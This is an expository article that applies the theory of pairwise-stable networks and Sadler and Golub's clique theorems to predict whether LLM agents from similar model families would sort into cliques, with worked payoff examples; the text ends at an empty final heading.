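# Whether AI agents with similar training sort into cliques: what the theory of pairwise-stable networks predicts

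## The question and the concepts it needs

Network formation theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how people, firms or other decision makers choose whom to connect with, and which patterns of connection last. Economists developed it for friendships, trading partnerships and research alliances between companies, but in principle it also applies to AI agents that can choose their working partners. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots) chooses actions, including messages to other agents. Developers now run such agents in groups, which may mix models from several companies.

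The question is whether agents with similar training will link, share information and coordinate mainly with one another. *Games on Endogenous Networks* (Sadler and Golub, 2021) seems to bear on it directly. The paper studies agents who choose both their partners and their behaviour. It proves that, under certain conditions on payoffs, the networks that last take simple forms, one of which is a division into separate groups of similar members. This result predicts something about LLM agents only if they meet those conditions, and checking that requires a few precisely defined terms.

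### A setting with two model families

Six LLM agents work on a stream of shared tasks, such as auditing a company's accounts. A1, A2 and A3 run on models from Family A, and B1, B2 and B3 run on models from Family B. A model family is one developer's line of models, built with related data and methods, and is the usual stand-in for "similar training". Each agent decides how much effort to spend checking its work before passing it on, and with which of the other five to keep an open channel for exchanging results.

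A link is an open channel between two agents, a standing relation that both must accept and either can end. A network is the list of all links that exist at a given moment. The need for consent rules out one-way relations, such as A1 reading B1's results from a public log without B1's agreement. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, treats one-way networks as a separate case that needs different modelling. Channels here are also either open or closed, though actual channels vary in how much traffic they carry. Fixary, Castera and Laraki (2026), in *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games*, let the strength of a relation vary and give each agent a limited budget of time or attention to divide. The clique result uses the simpler open-or-closed version.

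An agent's action is the behaviour it chooses apart from its links, placed on a scale from low to high. Here, the action is the effort it puts into checking. Its payoff is a number for how well it does by whatever standard guides its choices. An agent prefers one situation to another when its payoff is higher in the first, and this use of "prefers" implies nothing about feelings or experience.

An agent's type is the fixed trait that determines what it would do alone, and the action it would choose with no links is its privately optimal action. If Family A agents working alone would recalculate every figure, while Family B agents would spot-check a few, the two families would differ in type. Type is distinct from family, which is where a model came from, because two models from one developer could differ a good deal in carefulness and two from rival developers could be equally careful.

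A clique is a set of agents who are all linked to one another. A1, A2 and A3 form a clique if the channels A1–A2, A2–A3 and A1–A3 are all open. If A1–A3 is closed, A1 and A3 can still pass results to each other through A2, but the three are no longer a clique. Members of a clique may also have links to outsiders.

Homophily is the tendency to link with similar agents more often than chance would produce. The term comes from sociology. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews evidence of it in marriage, friendship, work and appearing together in public.

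### Pairwise stability

The standard test of whether a network will last comes from Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*. Write g for the network and ij for the link between agents i and j. Then g + ij is the network with that link added, g − ij is the network with it removed, and uᵢ(g) is agent i's payoff in network g. The network g is pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

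1. For every link ij in g, uᵢ(g) ≥ uᵢ(g − ij) and uⱼ(g) ≥ uⱼ(g − ij). In words, no agent gains by dropping a link.
2. For every link ij not in g, if uᵢ(g + ij) > uᵢ(g), then uⱼ(g + ij) < uⱼ(g). In words, whenever one agent would gain from a new link, the other would lose by it.

Under the second condition, if A1 would gain from a channel with B1 and B1 is indifferent, the channel opens, so a network without it is not stable.

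Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone, is a poor fit for networks whose links require mutual consent. Suppose all six agents announce at once whom they want as partners, and a channel opens wherever two agents name each other. It is then always an equilibrium for every agent to name nobody, however valuable the channels would be, because no agent gains by naming a partner who has not named it back. Jackson calls this outcome especially unnatural when links benefit the agents. Pairwise stability avoids it by letting two agents open a link together.

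A small example with only A1, A2 and B1 shows how the test works, using the payoffs of Jackson and Wolinsky's "connections model". An agent gains 0.8 from a direct partner's results and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from results that arrive through a go-between, because relaying loses some of their value. Maintaining an open channel subtracts 0.3 from the payoff of each of its two agents.

Start with the network in which A2 has channels to both A1 and B1, and those two have none to each other. A2 receives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0. A1 and B1 each receive 0.8 + 0.64 − 0.3 = 1.14. If A2 drops a channel, its payoff falls to 0.5. If A1 or B1 drops its only channel, its payoff falls to zero. The first condition holds. If A1 and B1 open a channel to each other, each receives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0, which is less than 1.14, so neither gains and the second condition holds too. The network is pairwise stable. The other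 possible shapes all fail:

| Network | Payoffs | A change that pays | Pairwise stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channels | 0 for each agent | Any two agents open a channel and go from 0 to 0.5 | No |
| One channel | 0.5, 0.5 and 0 | The isolated agent (0 to 1.14) links with either of the others (0.5 to 1.0) | No |
| Two channels | 1.0 in the middle, 1.14 at the ends | None | Yes |
| Three channels | 1.0 for each agent | Any agent drops one channel and goes from 1.0 to 1.14 | No |

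Model family did not affect these calculations. The agent in the middle could equally be B1, in which case the stable network would contain no link within Family A. So pairwise stability does not by itself predict sorting. Any such prediction has to come from the payoffs, particularly from how they depend on the agents' types and actions.

A stable network also may not serve the group well. If the cost of a channel rises to 0.9, the two-channel network still produces a positive total, 0.88, but the agent in the middle receives −0.2 and does better by dropping a channel. The remaining pair then receive −0.1 each, and either gains by closing their channel. Only the empty network is stable, although the three agents would have a higher total with two channels open. Jackson and Wolinsky's main finding was that this conflict between stability and total value is widespread.

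### When agents also choose their effort

So far the agents have chosen only their links. In the audit they also choose how carefully to check, and the two choices affect each other, since a channel to a careful agent may be worth more than a channel to a careless one. Sadler and Golub therefore test an outcome that consists of a network g together with a list of everyone's actions, a. The payoff becomes uᵢ(g, a), and the outcome is pairwise stable if:

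1. given the links, the actions form a Nash equilibrium, so that no agent gains by changing its own action;
2. given the actions, the links are pairwise stable in Jackson and Wolinsky's sense.

The effort condition and the link condition must hold at the same time. Suppose effort runs from 0 to 10, A1 works at 8, B1 works at 2, and both want to keep the link between them. If B1's best effort given this link is 4, the outcome is not stable, even though the link passes its test. When B1 moves to 4, A1's effort and every link must be tested again at the new effort levels.

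The definition covers only one change at a time, so a network can be pairwise stable even when an agent would gain by dropping several links together. Suppose A2 has channels to A1 and B1. Each channel adds 0.2 to A2's payoff, but having any channels requires software to handle incoming results, which subtracts 0.5. A2's payoff is therefore 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Dropping one channel would lower it to −0.3, while dropping both would raise it to zero. If A1 and B1 each gain from their channel to A2 and would lose from a channel to each other, the network is pairwise stable, even though A2 would be better off leaving.

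Pairwise Nash stability closes this gap by letting an agent drop any number of its links at once. Where agents also choose actions, an agent may change its action in the same step. New links still form one at a time and by mutual consent. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç (2008), in *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation*, worked out when the stricter test makes a difference for agents who choose only links. The same networks pass both tests exactly when, in every pairwise stable network, no agent gains by cutting several of its links together. For this, it is enough that any group of an agent's existing links is worth at least as much to it as the sum of what it would lose by cutting each one alone. The connections model meets this condition. The example with the fixed software cost does not, because A2 would lose 0.2 by cutting either channel alone but gain 0.1 by cutting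 both.

Neither version of the test considers a joint move by more than two agents, such as three agents agreeing to leave their present partners and link up among themselves. Jackson describes pairwise stability as a "necessary but not sufficient" requirement for a network to last. Failing the test is good evidence that a network will change, but passing it is weaker evidence that the network will last.

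### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Similar agents stick together" can mean that agents prefer similar partners, that the network shows homophily, or that the network divides into homogeneous cliques, with every agent linked to all of its own kind and to no other agents. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

A network can show homophily even when preferences for similar partners are weak. The simplest cause is the relative size of the groups. If nine agents in ten came from Family A, most of a Family A agent's partners would also be from Family A, however agents chose them. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily. They call any excess over the baseline "inbreeding homophily", and warn that it doesn't reflect choice alone, because organisations and shared activities also affect who meets whom. For example, a scheduler that always put Family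 A agents on the same tasks would bring them into contact with each other more often.

*Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance in high school friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2010) separates the effects of preference and meeting opportunities in data from 84 American high schools. It infers preference from how many friends students make. Students who strongly prefer friends of their own race will make more friends where they meet their own race more often, while students without that preference will not. Asian students had only a slight preference, valuing friendships with other races 90% as much as friendships with other Asians. But their meetings were so skewed that, in a school where they made up half the pool, more than 90% of the people they met would be Asian. White students had a stronger preference, valuing friendships with other races 75% as much as friendships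 with other white students, and no skew in meetings. Both groups therefore showed homophily, but for largely different reasons. Counting links between LLM agents would not distinguish these reasons either, unless the experimenter controlled who could meet whom.

A network can show strong homophily without containing any homogeneous cliques. Currarini and colleagues measure homophily with the index (q − w)/(1 − w), where q is the share of a group's links that stay inside the group and w is the group's share of the population. The index is 0 when a group links to its own members in proportion to their share of the population, and 1 when all its links stay inside. Suppose the six auditing agents have the channels A1–A2, A2–A3, B1–B2, B2–B3 and A1–B1. Family A's agents have five link ends between them, and four lead to another Family A agent, so q is 0.8, w is 0.5 and the index is 0.6. (An agent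 cannot link to itself, so a fairer baseline for a group this small is two possible partners out of five, which gives about 0.67.) Homophily is strong, but A1 and A3 have no channel between them, and A1 has one to the other family. Removing A1–B1 raises the index to 1 but still leaves no clique of three.

Agents with no preference for similar partners can still form homogeneous cliques. They will do so if every agent gains more from a careful partner than from a careless one, and careful agents have little need of partners and accept only careful ones. The careless agents also want careful partners but are left with one another. If the two families differ in carefulness, the network splits by family even though no agent considers family. The clique theorem concerns incentives of this general sort, so asking agents which partners they like would not settle whether it applies.

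### What has to be checked

To judge whether the theorem predicts sorting among LLM agents, we need to check six things. They come in this order because failing an early check can make the later ones pointless.

1. Payoffs. The theorem needs incentives of a particular form, including whether higher effort makes an agent a more attractive partner and whether it makes the agent want links more or less.
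2. Existence. There may be no stable network to predict. As Fixary and colleagues note, agents can go on making changes that each look like an improvement and end up going round in a circle.
3. Training and behaviour. The theorem sorts agents by type, so it says something about model families only if agents from one family behave alike and differ from agents of the other.
4. Knowledge of types. A1 can refuse careless partners only if it has some way of telling which agents are careless.
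5. Foresight. Pairwise stability fits myopic agents, who judge a link by its immediate effect. Farsighted agents, who judge it by where the change will lead, may keep or refuse different links.
6. Observed networks. Where LLM agents have already chosen their own partners, the links they formed can be compared with the prediction, provided that the comparison looks for cliques and does not stop at homophily.

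## The theorem that predicts cliques

*Games on Endogenous Networks* contains two results about cliques. A structural theorem describes the shape of every stable network when payoffs meet certain conditions. A proposition gives conditions under which a network divided into cliques, with no links between them, is stable. The proposition is closer to the claim that similar agents stick together, but it requires more assumptions.

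*Games on Endogenous Networks* numbers its results differently in different versions. In the August 2021 version, Theorem 1 lists four kinds of payoffs and the network shape that follows from each. The February 2024 revision, which is the latest, has a more general Theorem 1, gives the four cases as Corollary 1, and gives the result on separate cliques as Proposition 3. The numbers used here are from the revision. Golub, one of the paper's two authors, still lists it as a working paper, with an extended abstract at a 2025 conference.

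### What the payoffs may contain

From here on, G stands for the network and s for the list of everyone's actions, which leaves the letter g free for the value of a link. Agent i's payoff has the form

uᵢ(G, s) = vᵢ(s) + Σⱼ g(sᵢ, sⱼ), where the sum runs over i's partners j.

The term vᵢ(s) is what agent i receives regardless of its links. It can differ between agents and can depend on everyone's actions in any way. In the audit, it might combine the effort i spends on checking with the benefit i gets from the whole audit being right. The term g(sᵢ, sⱼ) is the net value to i of a link with j, and it depends only on i's and j's actions.

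This form excludes any direct effect of third parties. A channel to B1 must be worth the same to A1 whether or not B1 also has a channel to B2. The connections model does not fit, because in it a new channel's value depends on whether the same results already arrive through a go-between. A fixed cost for software that handles incoming results does not fit either, because only an agent's first channel incurs it. Third parties can still matter indirectly. If a channel to B2 leads B1 to work harder, B1 becomes a better partner for A1.

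The form also applies the same function g to every pair, so A1 cannot value A2 above B1 when both work equally hard. This rules out a built-in preference for one's own model family, as well as a saving that arises only between two models from one developer, for example because they summarise their results in the same way. Either could make a network of LLM agents sort by family, but the cause would differ from the one in the theorem.

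The paper relaxes the form in two ways. Each agent may have its own cost of linking, cᵢ(sᵢ), as long as g rises or falls steadily in each action. Alternatively, an agent-specific score hᵢ(sᵢ) may replace the raw action, so that an hour of checking by a more capable agent counts for more. The ranking of agents then follows their scores. An agent's score must be the same for every potential partner, so it cannot make A2 a good partner for Family A and a poor one for Family B.

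### Two conditions on the value of a link

The theorem requires one condition on how the value of a link varies with the partner's action, r, and another on how it varies with the agent's own action, s.

- **Positive spillovers:** if a link is worth having with a partner at action r, it is also worth having with a partner at any higher action. In symbols, g(s, r) ≥ 0 implies g(s, r′) ≥ 0 whenever r′ > r. With **negative spillovers**, the implication holds whenever r′ < r.
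- **Action-link complements:** if a link is worth having for an agent at action s, it is also worth having for an agent at any higher action. In symbols, g(s, r) ≥ 0 implies g(s′, r) ≥ 0 whenever s′ > s. With **action-link substitutes**, the implication holds whenever s′ < s.

Each implication must also hold with > in place of ≥. The conditions depend only on whether a link is worth having, so the size of the gain or loss doesn't matter.

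Under either kind of spillover, all agents rank potential partners in the same order, though some accept more partners than others. Golub stresses this agreement in summarizing the paper. Agents who directly prefer similar partners don't share a ranking. Suppose a link is worth 3 minus the gap between the two agents' efforts. An agent working at 8 would then prefer a partner at 8 to one at 2, while an agent working at 2 would prefer the reverse. The theorem therefore does not cover such agents, even though they too would form groups.

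Combining the two conditions gives four cases:

| | Positive spillovers | Negative spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| **Action-link complements** | Nested split graph; agents with more links take higher actions | Ordered overlapping cliques |
| **Action-link substitutes** | Ordered overlapping cliques | Nested split graph; agents with more links take lower actions |

Checking effort in the audit is plausibly a case of positive spillovers and substitutes, since careful agents make better partners but have less time and less need for exchanges.

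Now let the action be the effort an agent puts into keeping an organised record of its findings. A good record is useful to partners, and it also lets the agent integrate incoming results quickly, which makes each channel more valuable to it. Spillovers are again positive, but actions and links are now complements, and the agents with the best records become hubs.

Negative spillovers with complements could arise if a developer scored each agent's output and deducted points whenever a partner's output was higher. Productive partners would then be unattractive, but a productive agent would accept links more readily because it would lose few points to its partners. The paper's own example is a competition for status, in which people who spend conspicuously make their friends look worse.

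The remaining case, negative spillovers with substitutes, would arise if the action were how much unverified speculation an agent sends out. Partners have to read it, and an agent producing it has less time to read what its partners send. The agents who speculate least end up with the most links.

The network's shape depends on whether the most attractive partners are also the most eager for links, as in a nested split graph, or the choosiest, as in the clique cases. In a nested split graph, if agent A is both more attractive and more eager than agent B, everyone who accepts B also accepts A, and A accepts everyone B accepts, so A's partners include all of B's.

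If we reversed the scale of the action and measured carelessness instead of care, positive spillovers would become negative and substitutes would become complements, but the audit would still fall in a clique case.

Theorem 1 is stated without the payoff formula. It requires that agents agree on who is the more desirable partner, and that an agent who falls between two others in desirability also falls between them in readiness to link. Ranking the agents by desirability and by readiness to link then gives either the same order or exactly opposite orders. The network is a nested split graph if the orders match, and a set of ordered overlapping cliques if they are opposite.

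Similarity between agents does not guarantee cliques. Hellmann (2020), in *Pairwise stable networks in homogeneous societies with weak link externalities*, studied players who start out identical. Under strong conditions, including a form of complementarity between links, every pairwise stable network among them is a nested split graph. Six copies of one model could therefore form a hierarchy, with one copy linked to all the others.

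### What counts as ordered overlapping cliques

A network consists of ordered overlapping cliques if we can rank the agents so that each agent and its partners form an unbroken stretch of the ranking, and neither end of this stretch moves down as we go up the ranking. Two separate cliques, the complete network (where everyone is linked to everyone) and the empty network (where no one is linked) all satisfy this definition.

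The structural theorem alone does not predict large or tightly knit groups, because even a simple chain has the structure it describes. Suppose the six auditing agents have only the channels A3–A2, A2–A1, A1–B1, B1–B2 and B2–B3. Each agent's partners are then its immediate neighbours in the ranking, and every clique has just two members.

It does exclude some common arrangements, such as a coordinator linked to three assistants who have no links to one another. At least two of the assistants must fall on the same side of the coordinator in the ranking. The nearer one then lies between the coordinator and the farther one, so the definition requires a link between the two assistants. The arrangement is a nested split graph, so it can be stable in the other two cases. Finding it among LLM agents who were free to choose their links would count against the clique cases.

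### Why agents in the middle must be linked

The clique half of the theorem rests on a short argument. Take positive spillovers and substitutes, and three agents with sᵢ > sⱼ > sₖ. Agent i works hardest, k least, and j somewhere in between. Suppose that the outcome is stable and that i and k have a link. Since i does not gain by dropping it, g(sᵢ, sₖ) ≥ 0. The rest follows from this one inequality:

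1. Agent j accepts k. The harder-working i accepts k, and under substitutes an agent with a lower action accepts any partner that an agent with a higher action accepts. So g(sⱼ, sₖ) ≥ 0.
2. Agent j accepts i. It accepts k, and i works harder than k, so positive spillovers give g(sⱼ, sᵢ) ≥ 0.
3. Agent i accepts j. It accepts k, and j works harder than k, so positive spillovers give g(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≥ 0.
4. Agent k accepts j. By step 3, i accepts j, and k has a lower action than i, so substitutes give g(sₖ, sⱼ) ≥ 0.

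Both links, i–j and j–k, are therefore acceptable to both sides, and a stable network must contain them. The agent in the middle, j, is less demanding than i and more attractive than k, so if i and k can agree to a link, each can also agree to one with j.

The same holds for everyone between i and k. If agent m ranks between j and k, the same argument applied to j, m and k shows that j and m are linked, since j has a link to k. So all the agents from i down to k form a clique. The case of negative spillovers and complements needs no separate proof, because reversing the scale of actions turns it into this one.

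If two agents would each gain exactly nothing from a link, pairwise stability allows them to leave it unformed, and the network could have a gap. Corollary 1 therefore requires strict pairwise stability, which means that no agent is indifferent about keeping a link it has, and no unlinked pair are both indifferent about adding one. The 2021 version of *Games on Endogenous Networks* instead uses slightly stronger conditions. Under these, a better partner always turns indifference into a strict gain, and ordinary pairwise stability is enough when actions differ.

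### The ranking follows actions, not types

This argument uses the actions agents take in the stable outcome, with their links in place. Ranking agents by these actions can give a different order from ranking them by the actions they would take alone.

For a worked example, let the value of a link be g(sᵢ, sⱼ) = 3 + sⱼ − sᵢ. A channel brings a fixed benefit of 3 plus the partner's effort, and costs the agent an amount equal to its own effort, because careful agents have less time to spare. Spillovers are positive, and actions and links are substitutes. Two agents both accept a link when their efforts differ by no more than 3. Let the rest of the payoff be vᵢ = bᵢsᵢ − ½sᵢ². An agent alone then chooses effort bᵢ, and each link lowers its best effort by 1. The following outcome is pairwise stable:

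| Agent | Effort alone | Partners | Effort in the stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | A2, A3 | 7 |
| A2 | 8.2 | A1, A3 | 6.2 |
| A3 | 8.4 | A1, A2, B1 | 5.4 |
| B1 | 6 | A3, B2, B3 | 3 |
| B2 | 4 | B1, B3 | 2 |
| B3 | 3 | B1, B2 | 1 |

Every linked pair differs by less than 3 in the last column, and every unlinked pair by more than 3. Ranked by that column, the agents form three overlapping cliques: the three A agents, the pair A3 and B1, and the three B agents. The agents sort mostly by family, but the theorem also allows the link between A3 and B1, which belong to different families.

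The pattern breaks when agents are ranked by type, the effort each would make alone. A3 has a link to B1, but A2 refuses one, even though its type (8.2) lies between A3's (8.4) and B1's (6). The link would be worth 3 + 3 − 6.2 = −0.2 to A2. A3 would be slightly more careful than A2 if both were alone, but its extra link has lowered its effort below A2's.

Ugo Bolletta made this mistake in a theorem he published in 2021 about students who choose their study partners and how hard to work. The theorem states that any two linked students belong to a clique with everyone whose type lies between theirs. Golub, Hsieh and Sadler (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Characterizing Network Formation with Endogenous Behavior*, refuted it with a stable network of three students. The student of the highest type has links to both of the others, but the middle student refuses to link with the lowest. In another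 example, a student of lower type puts in effort of 14 while one of higher type puts in 11, because they have different partners. A newcomer does better by linking with the student of lower type.

Ranking students by action does not fix Bolletta's result. In his model, students respond to the average effort of their partners, so each partner has less influence as the number of partners grows. The value of a link then depends on how many other links a student has, which the payoff form above does not allow. Golub and colleagues point out that the three-student network has the gap even with this ranking.

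Agents of exactly the same type can also end up in different cliques, even when nothing in their training distinguishes them. In the status model of *Games on Endogenous Networks*, each link gives an agent 1, minus δ times any amount by which the partner's action exceeds the agent's own. All agents have the same privately optimal action b. Members of a clique push one another upward, and the highest action that a clique of k members can sustain is b + (k − 1)δ. Suppose δ = 1.2 and six identical agents are divided into cliques of one, two and three. If each clique keeps to its highest sustainable action, the actions are b, b + 1.2 and b + 2.4. A link between the clique of two and the clique of three would give the less active agent 1 − 1.2 × 1.2 = −0.44, so it refuses. The single agent refuses links to both larger cliques for the same reason, so the division is stable.

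### When the cliques separate

Proposition 3 connects cliques to types. It uses a narrower payoff,

uᵢ(G, s) = v(sᵢ, tᵢ) + Σⱼ g(sᵢ, sⱼ),

in which tᵢ is agent i's type and v is one function shared by all. Apart from its links, an agent's payoff now depends only on its own action and type. There are finitely many types, actions come from a closed interval such as 0 to 10, v and g are continuous, and each agent always has a single best action. Write s*(t) for the privately optimal action of type t.

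Types form natural cliques if we can divide them into groups that meet two requirements:

- For any two types t and t′ in the same group, including two agents of one type, g(s*(t), s*(t′)) ≥ 0. Both sides accept the link when each takes its privately optimal action.
- For any two types in different groups, at least one side would lose by the link at those actions.

With the link value 3 + sⱼ − sᵢ, types whose privately optimal efforts are 9, 8 and 7 form one natural clique, and types at 3, 2 and 1 form another. The types in the table above do not form natural cliques because, at their privately optimal efforts, A3 would accept B1 and B1 would accept B2, which would put all three in one group, but A3 would refuse B2.

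Natural cliques describe what agents would accept before their links have had any effect on their behaviour. Once the links are in place, efforts can shift, and the groups may no longer want to stay apart. A second assumption limits the shift. Payoffs show a weak preference for conformity if an agent's best action, whatever its links and whatever its partners do, always satisfies

min(s*(tᵢ), lowest partner action) ≤ best action ≤ max(s*(tᵢ), highest partner action).

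Partners can move an agent's action toward their own, but not outside the range spanned by their actions and its privately optimal one. Agents meet the condition if links don't change their effort, or if their best effort is the average of their privately optimal effort and their partners' efforts.

Without this assumption, natural cliques can merge. In the earlier payoff, each link lowers an agent's best effort by 1. Suppose four careful agents would work at 8 alone and two others at 4. At those efforts, the careful agents refuse links with the others, because such a link is worth 3 + 4 − 8 = −1 to them. But if the two groups form separate cliques, each careful agent has three links and works at 5, while each of the others has one link and works at 3. A link between the groups is then worth 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 to the careful agent and 5 to its partner, so they form it. The payoff violates the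 conformity condition because a careful agent with three partners who all worked at 8 would choose 5.

If types form natural cliques, payoffs show a weak preference for conformity, and the game falls in either of the two clique cases, then some pairwise stable outcome has a network that divides agents exactly into their natural cliques (Proposition 3). In that network, every agent is linked to everyone in its own clique and to nobody else.

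The proof covers the case of positive spillovers and substitutes. It starts with the network of natural cliques and considers the actions agents would take there. Let p be the lowest and q the highest privately optimal action in a group. If all members act between p and q, conformity keeps each member's best action in that range. Best actions also vary continuously with the actions of others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies to continuous functions that map such a range into itself, so there is a list of actions within the range at which each member is acting optimally given what the others do. This satisfies the condition on actions, but the condition on links still has to be checked.

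For two agents i and j in the same group,

g(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≥ g(sᵢ, p) ≥ g(q, p) ≥ 0.

Under positive spillovers, replacing j's action with p, the lowest in the group, can only make j a worse partner. Under substitutes, replacing i's action with q, the highest, can only make i more demanding. The last inequality holds because the types at q and p belong to the same natural clique. So even the most demanding member would accept the least attractive one, and nobody gains by dropping a link.

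For two agents in different groups, let i belong to the group with higher actions and j to the group with lower ones. The groups cannot interleave. If a type from one group lay between two types from another, the argument about agents in the middle would make it acceptable to both, against the definition of natural cliques. Let p again be the lowest privately optimal action in the higher group, and let q′ be the highest in the lower group. Then

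g(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ g(p, sⱼ) ≤ g(p, q′) < 0.

Each replacement makes the link better for i. Lowering i's action to p makes i less demanding, and raising j's action to q′ makes j more attractive. The link's value to i is still negative after both replacements, because the definition of natural cliques requires one side to refuse, and under these conditions the more careful side always does. So i refuses j, and no link forms between the groups.

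The proof in the 2024 version of *Games on Endogenous Networks* has a slip at this point. It takes i from the lower group, so the last inequality generally fails, because a careless agent usually wants a careful partner. Taking i from the higher group fixes the proof, so the proposition still holds.

Both chains rely on g rising steadily with the partner's action and falling steadily with the agent's own. If g satisfies only the sign conditions, the same steps still hold as implications read from right to left. For example, if g(q, p) ≥ 0, then g(sᵢ, p) ≥ 0, and so g(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≥ 0.

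Proposition 3 guarantees that one stable outcome has this form, but there may be others. In one of the paper's examples, two separate cliques are stable, and so is the complete network on the same agents. An observer who found LLM agents in a complete network therefore could not conclude that the assumptions of Proposition 3 had failed. The proposition also does not show that agents starting without links would arrive at the cliques. Corollary 1, by contrast, covers every strictly stable outcome, but it leaves open whether any exists, and the paper's general existence result, Proposition 4, applies only to the two nested cases.

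### Where training enters

In Proposition 3, an agent's type appears in v but not in g, so only actions matter when agents decide on links. The natural cliques depend on types only through the privately optimal actions s*(t). Two types with the same privately optimal action may respond differently to their partners, but conformity keeps both types' actions within their group's range, so the difference does not affect which links form.

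"Similar training" can therefore matter only if it leads agents to behave similarly when they work alone. Suppose that links leave effort unchanged and are again worth 3 + sⱼ − sᵢ. Suppose also that A1, A2 and B1 work at effort 8, while A3, B2 and B3 work at effort 3, perhaps in A3's case because its instructions tell it to save time. The natural cliques are then {A1, A2, B1} and {A3, B2, B3}, and each contains both A and B agents. So an LLM agent's type depends on its instructions and tools as well as its training.

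The difference in training between the families must also be large enough, relative to the fixed benefit of a link, to divide the network. If all the Family A agents worked at 7 and all the Family B agents at 5, the gap of 2 would be too small for anyone to refuse a link, and the six agents would form a single natural clique. The same two families would separate completely if the fixed benefit fell from 3 to 1, because a careful agent would then lose 1 by linking with a careless one.

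## Computing the prediction for a small population

To see what the theorem predicts for a particular group of agents, we need a payoff with numbers in it. *Games on Endogenous Networks* supplies one in an example about students who choose their study partners and how hard to work. The same formulas describe the audit if checking effort takes the place of studying. Agent i's payoff is

uᵢ = bᵢsᵢ − ½sᵢ² + Σⱼ (sᵢsⱼ − ½sᵢ²), where the sum runs over i's partners j.

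An agent with no links does best at effort bᵢ, which stands for ability in the case of students and here stands for the checking effort that models of a given family choose when working alone. Suppose that bᵢ is 9 for Family A, 4 for Family B, and 6 for a third family, C.

An agent that works at effort s gets a value of g(s, r) = s·r − s²/2 from a link to a partner that works at effort r. The first term is a product because careful results are worth most to an agent that uses them carefully. The second term could represent the time the agent spends going through its partner's results to its own standard. The link is worth having when r is at least half of s, so two agents stay linked only if neither works more than twice as hard as the other. If one works exactly twice as hard, it is indifferent to the link and its partner gains, so a stable network must contain the link.

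A higher r makes a link more acceptable, which means spillovers are positive, and a higher s makes it less acceptable, which means actions and links are substitutes. This is one of the two cases in which the theory predicts cliques.

### Finding the efforts

For an agent with d links, the best effort satisfies (1 + d)sᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼ. This effort is the average of bᵢ, the effort the agent would choose alone, and the efforts of its partners, so these payoffs give agents a weak preference for conformity. Substituting it back into the payoff gives uᵢ = (1 + d)sᵢ²/2.

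In a clique of n agents with no outside links, adding up the equations for all members shows that their efforts have the same total, B, as they would if everyone worked alone. Each member's effort is then

sᵢ = (bᵢ + B)/(n + 1).

Suppose two Family B agents and three Family A agents are all linked to one another. The sum B is 4 + 4 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 35, so the Family B agents work at 39/6 = 6.5 and the Family A agents at 44/6 ≈ 7.33. The links make the careful agents less careful and the careless agents more careful.

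The table gives the results for three populations of five.

| Agents | Efforts alone | Efforts in the complete network | Other stable networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two B, two C, one A | 4, 4, 6, 6, 9 | 5.5, 5.5, 5.83, 5.83, 6.33 | None |
| Two B, one C, two A | 4, 4, 6, 9, 9 | 6, 6, 6.33, 6.83, 6.83 | None |
| Two B, three A | 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 | 6.5, 6.5, 7.33, 7.33, 7.33 | Separate cliques of B and A agents, at efforts 4 and 9 |

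The complete network is stable in all three populations, since no agent in it works close to twice as hard as another. Only the third population can also divide by family. Two B agents linked to each other stay at 4, since the average of 4 and 4 is 4, and the A agents stay at 9 for the same reason. A link between the groups would gain the B agent 28, but the A agent refuses it because it would be worth 9 × 4 − 81/2 = −4.5 to that agent.

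### What an intermediate family does

The third population has natural cliques. At their privately optimal efforts, agents of the same family accept each other, but A agents refuse B agents because A's effort of 9 is more than twice B's effort of 4. By Proposition 3, the division into these cliques is stable.

Adding one C agent removes the natural cliques. B (type 4) and C (type 6) accept each other, and so do C and A (type 9). This would put all three families in one group, but A refuses B, so Proposition 3 does not apply to this population. An agent of any type between 4.5 and 8 would have the same effect, because it would be careful enough for A and not too careful for B.

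The division fails in the second population. Suppose the two B agents form one clique, at effort 4, and the C agent joins the two A agents in another.

1. In the clique of three, the C agent works at 7.5 and the A agents at 8.25. The A agents still refuse the B agents, because 8.25 is more than twice 4.
2. The C agent accepts the B agents, because 7.5 is less than twice 4. It links with both.
3. Efforts adjust to about 5.17 for the B agents, 6.33 for the C agent and 7.67 for the A agents.
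4. The A agents now work less than twice as hard as the B agents, so all the remaining links form.

The C agent passes some of the B agents' influence to the A agents, and some of the A agents' influence to the B agents, until the two families are close enough to link directly. With two C agents and one A agent, as in the first population, the A agent's effort falls to 7.5 inside its own clique, and it accepts the B agents immediately.

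A population with no natural cliques can still divide, although Proposition 3 does not apply to it. Suppose there are seven B agents, one C agent and three A agents. If the C agent forms a clique with the B agents, they pull its effort down to 40/9 ≈ 4.44. The A agents, still at 9, refuse to link with it because 9 is more than twice 4.44, so the division is stable. An intermediate family therefore does not prevent sorting if one side has enough agents to absorb it.

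### Sorting can leave every agent worse off

In the third population, the payoff formula gives these values:

| Agent | Payoff in separate cliques | Payoff in the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| Each B agent | 2 × 4²/2 = 16 | 5 × 6.5²/2 ≈ 105.6 |
| Each A agent | 3 × 9²/2 = 121.5 | 5 × 7.33²/2 ≈ 134.4 |

The separate cliques are stable even though every agent, including the careful ones, does better in the complete network. An A agent that accepts one B agent loses 4.5 if it keeps its effort at 9. If it lowers its effort to the new best level, 7.75, its payoff is about 120.1, still less than the 121.5 it gets now. It would get 122.5 by linking with both B agents and lowering its effort to 7. But that move needs three agents to agree, and pairwise stability only covers new links added one at a time.

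The sizes of these payoffs depend on the formula, so a ratio such as 16 to 105.6 has no meaning outside the example. The payoffs also don't measure how well the audit goes. The five agents' efforts add up to 35 in both networks, so the separate cliques don't reduce the total amount of checking. But two agents in the separate cliques check with an effort of only 4, while every agent in the complete network checks with at least 6.5. Which network is better for the client depends on whether one careless check can let a serious error through.

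### Which of two stable networks to expect

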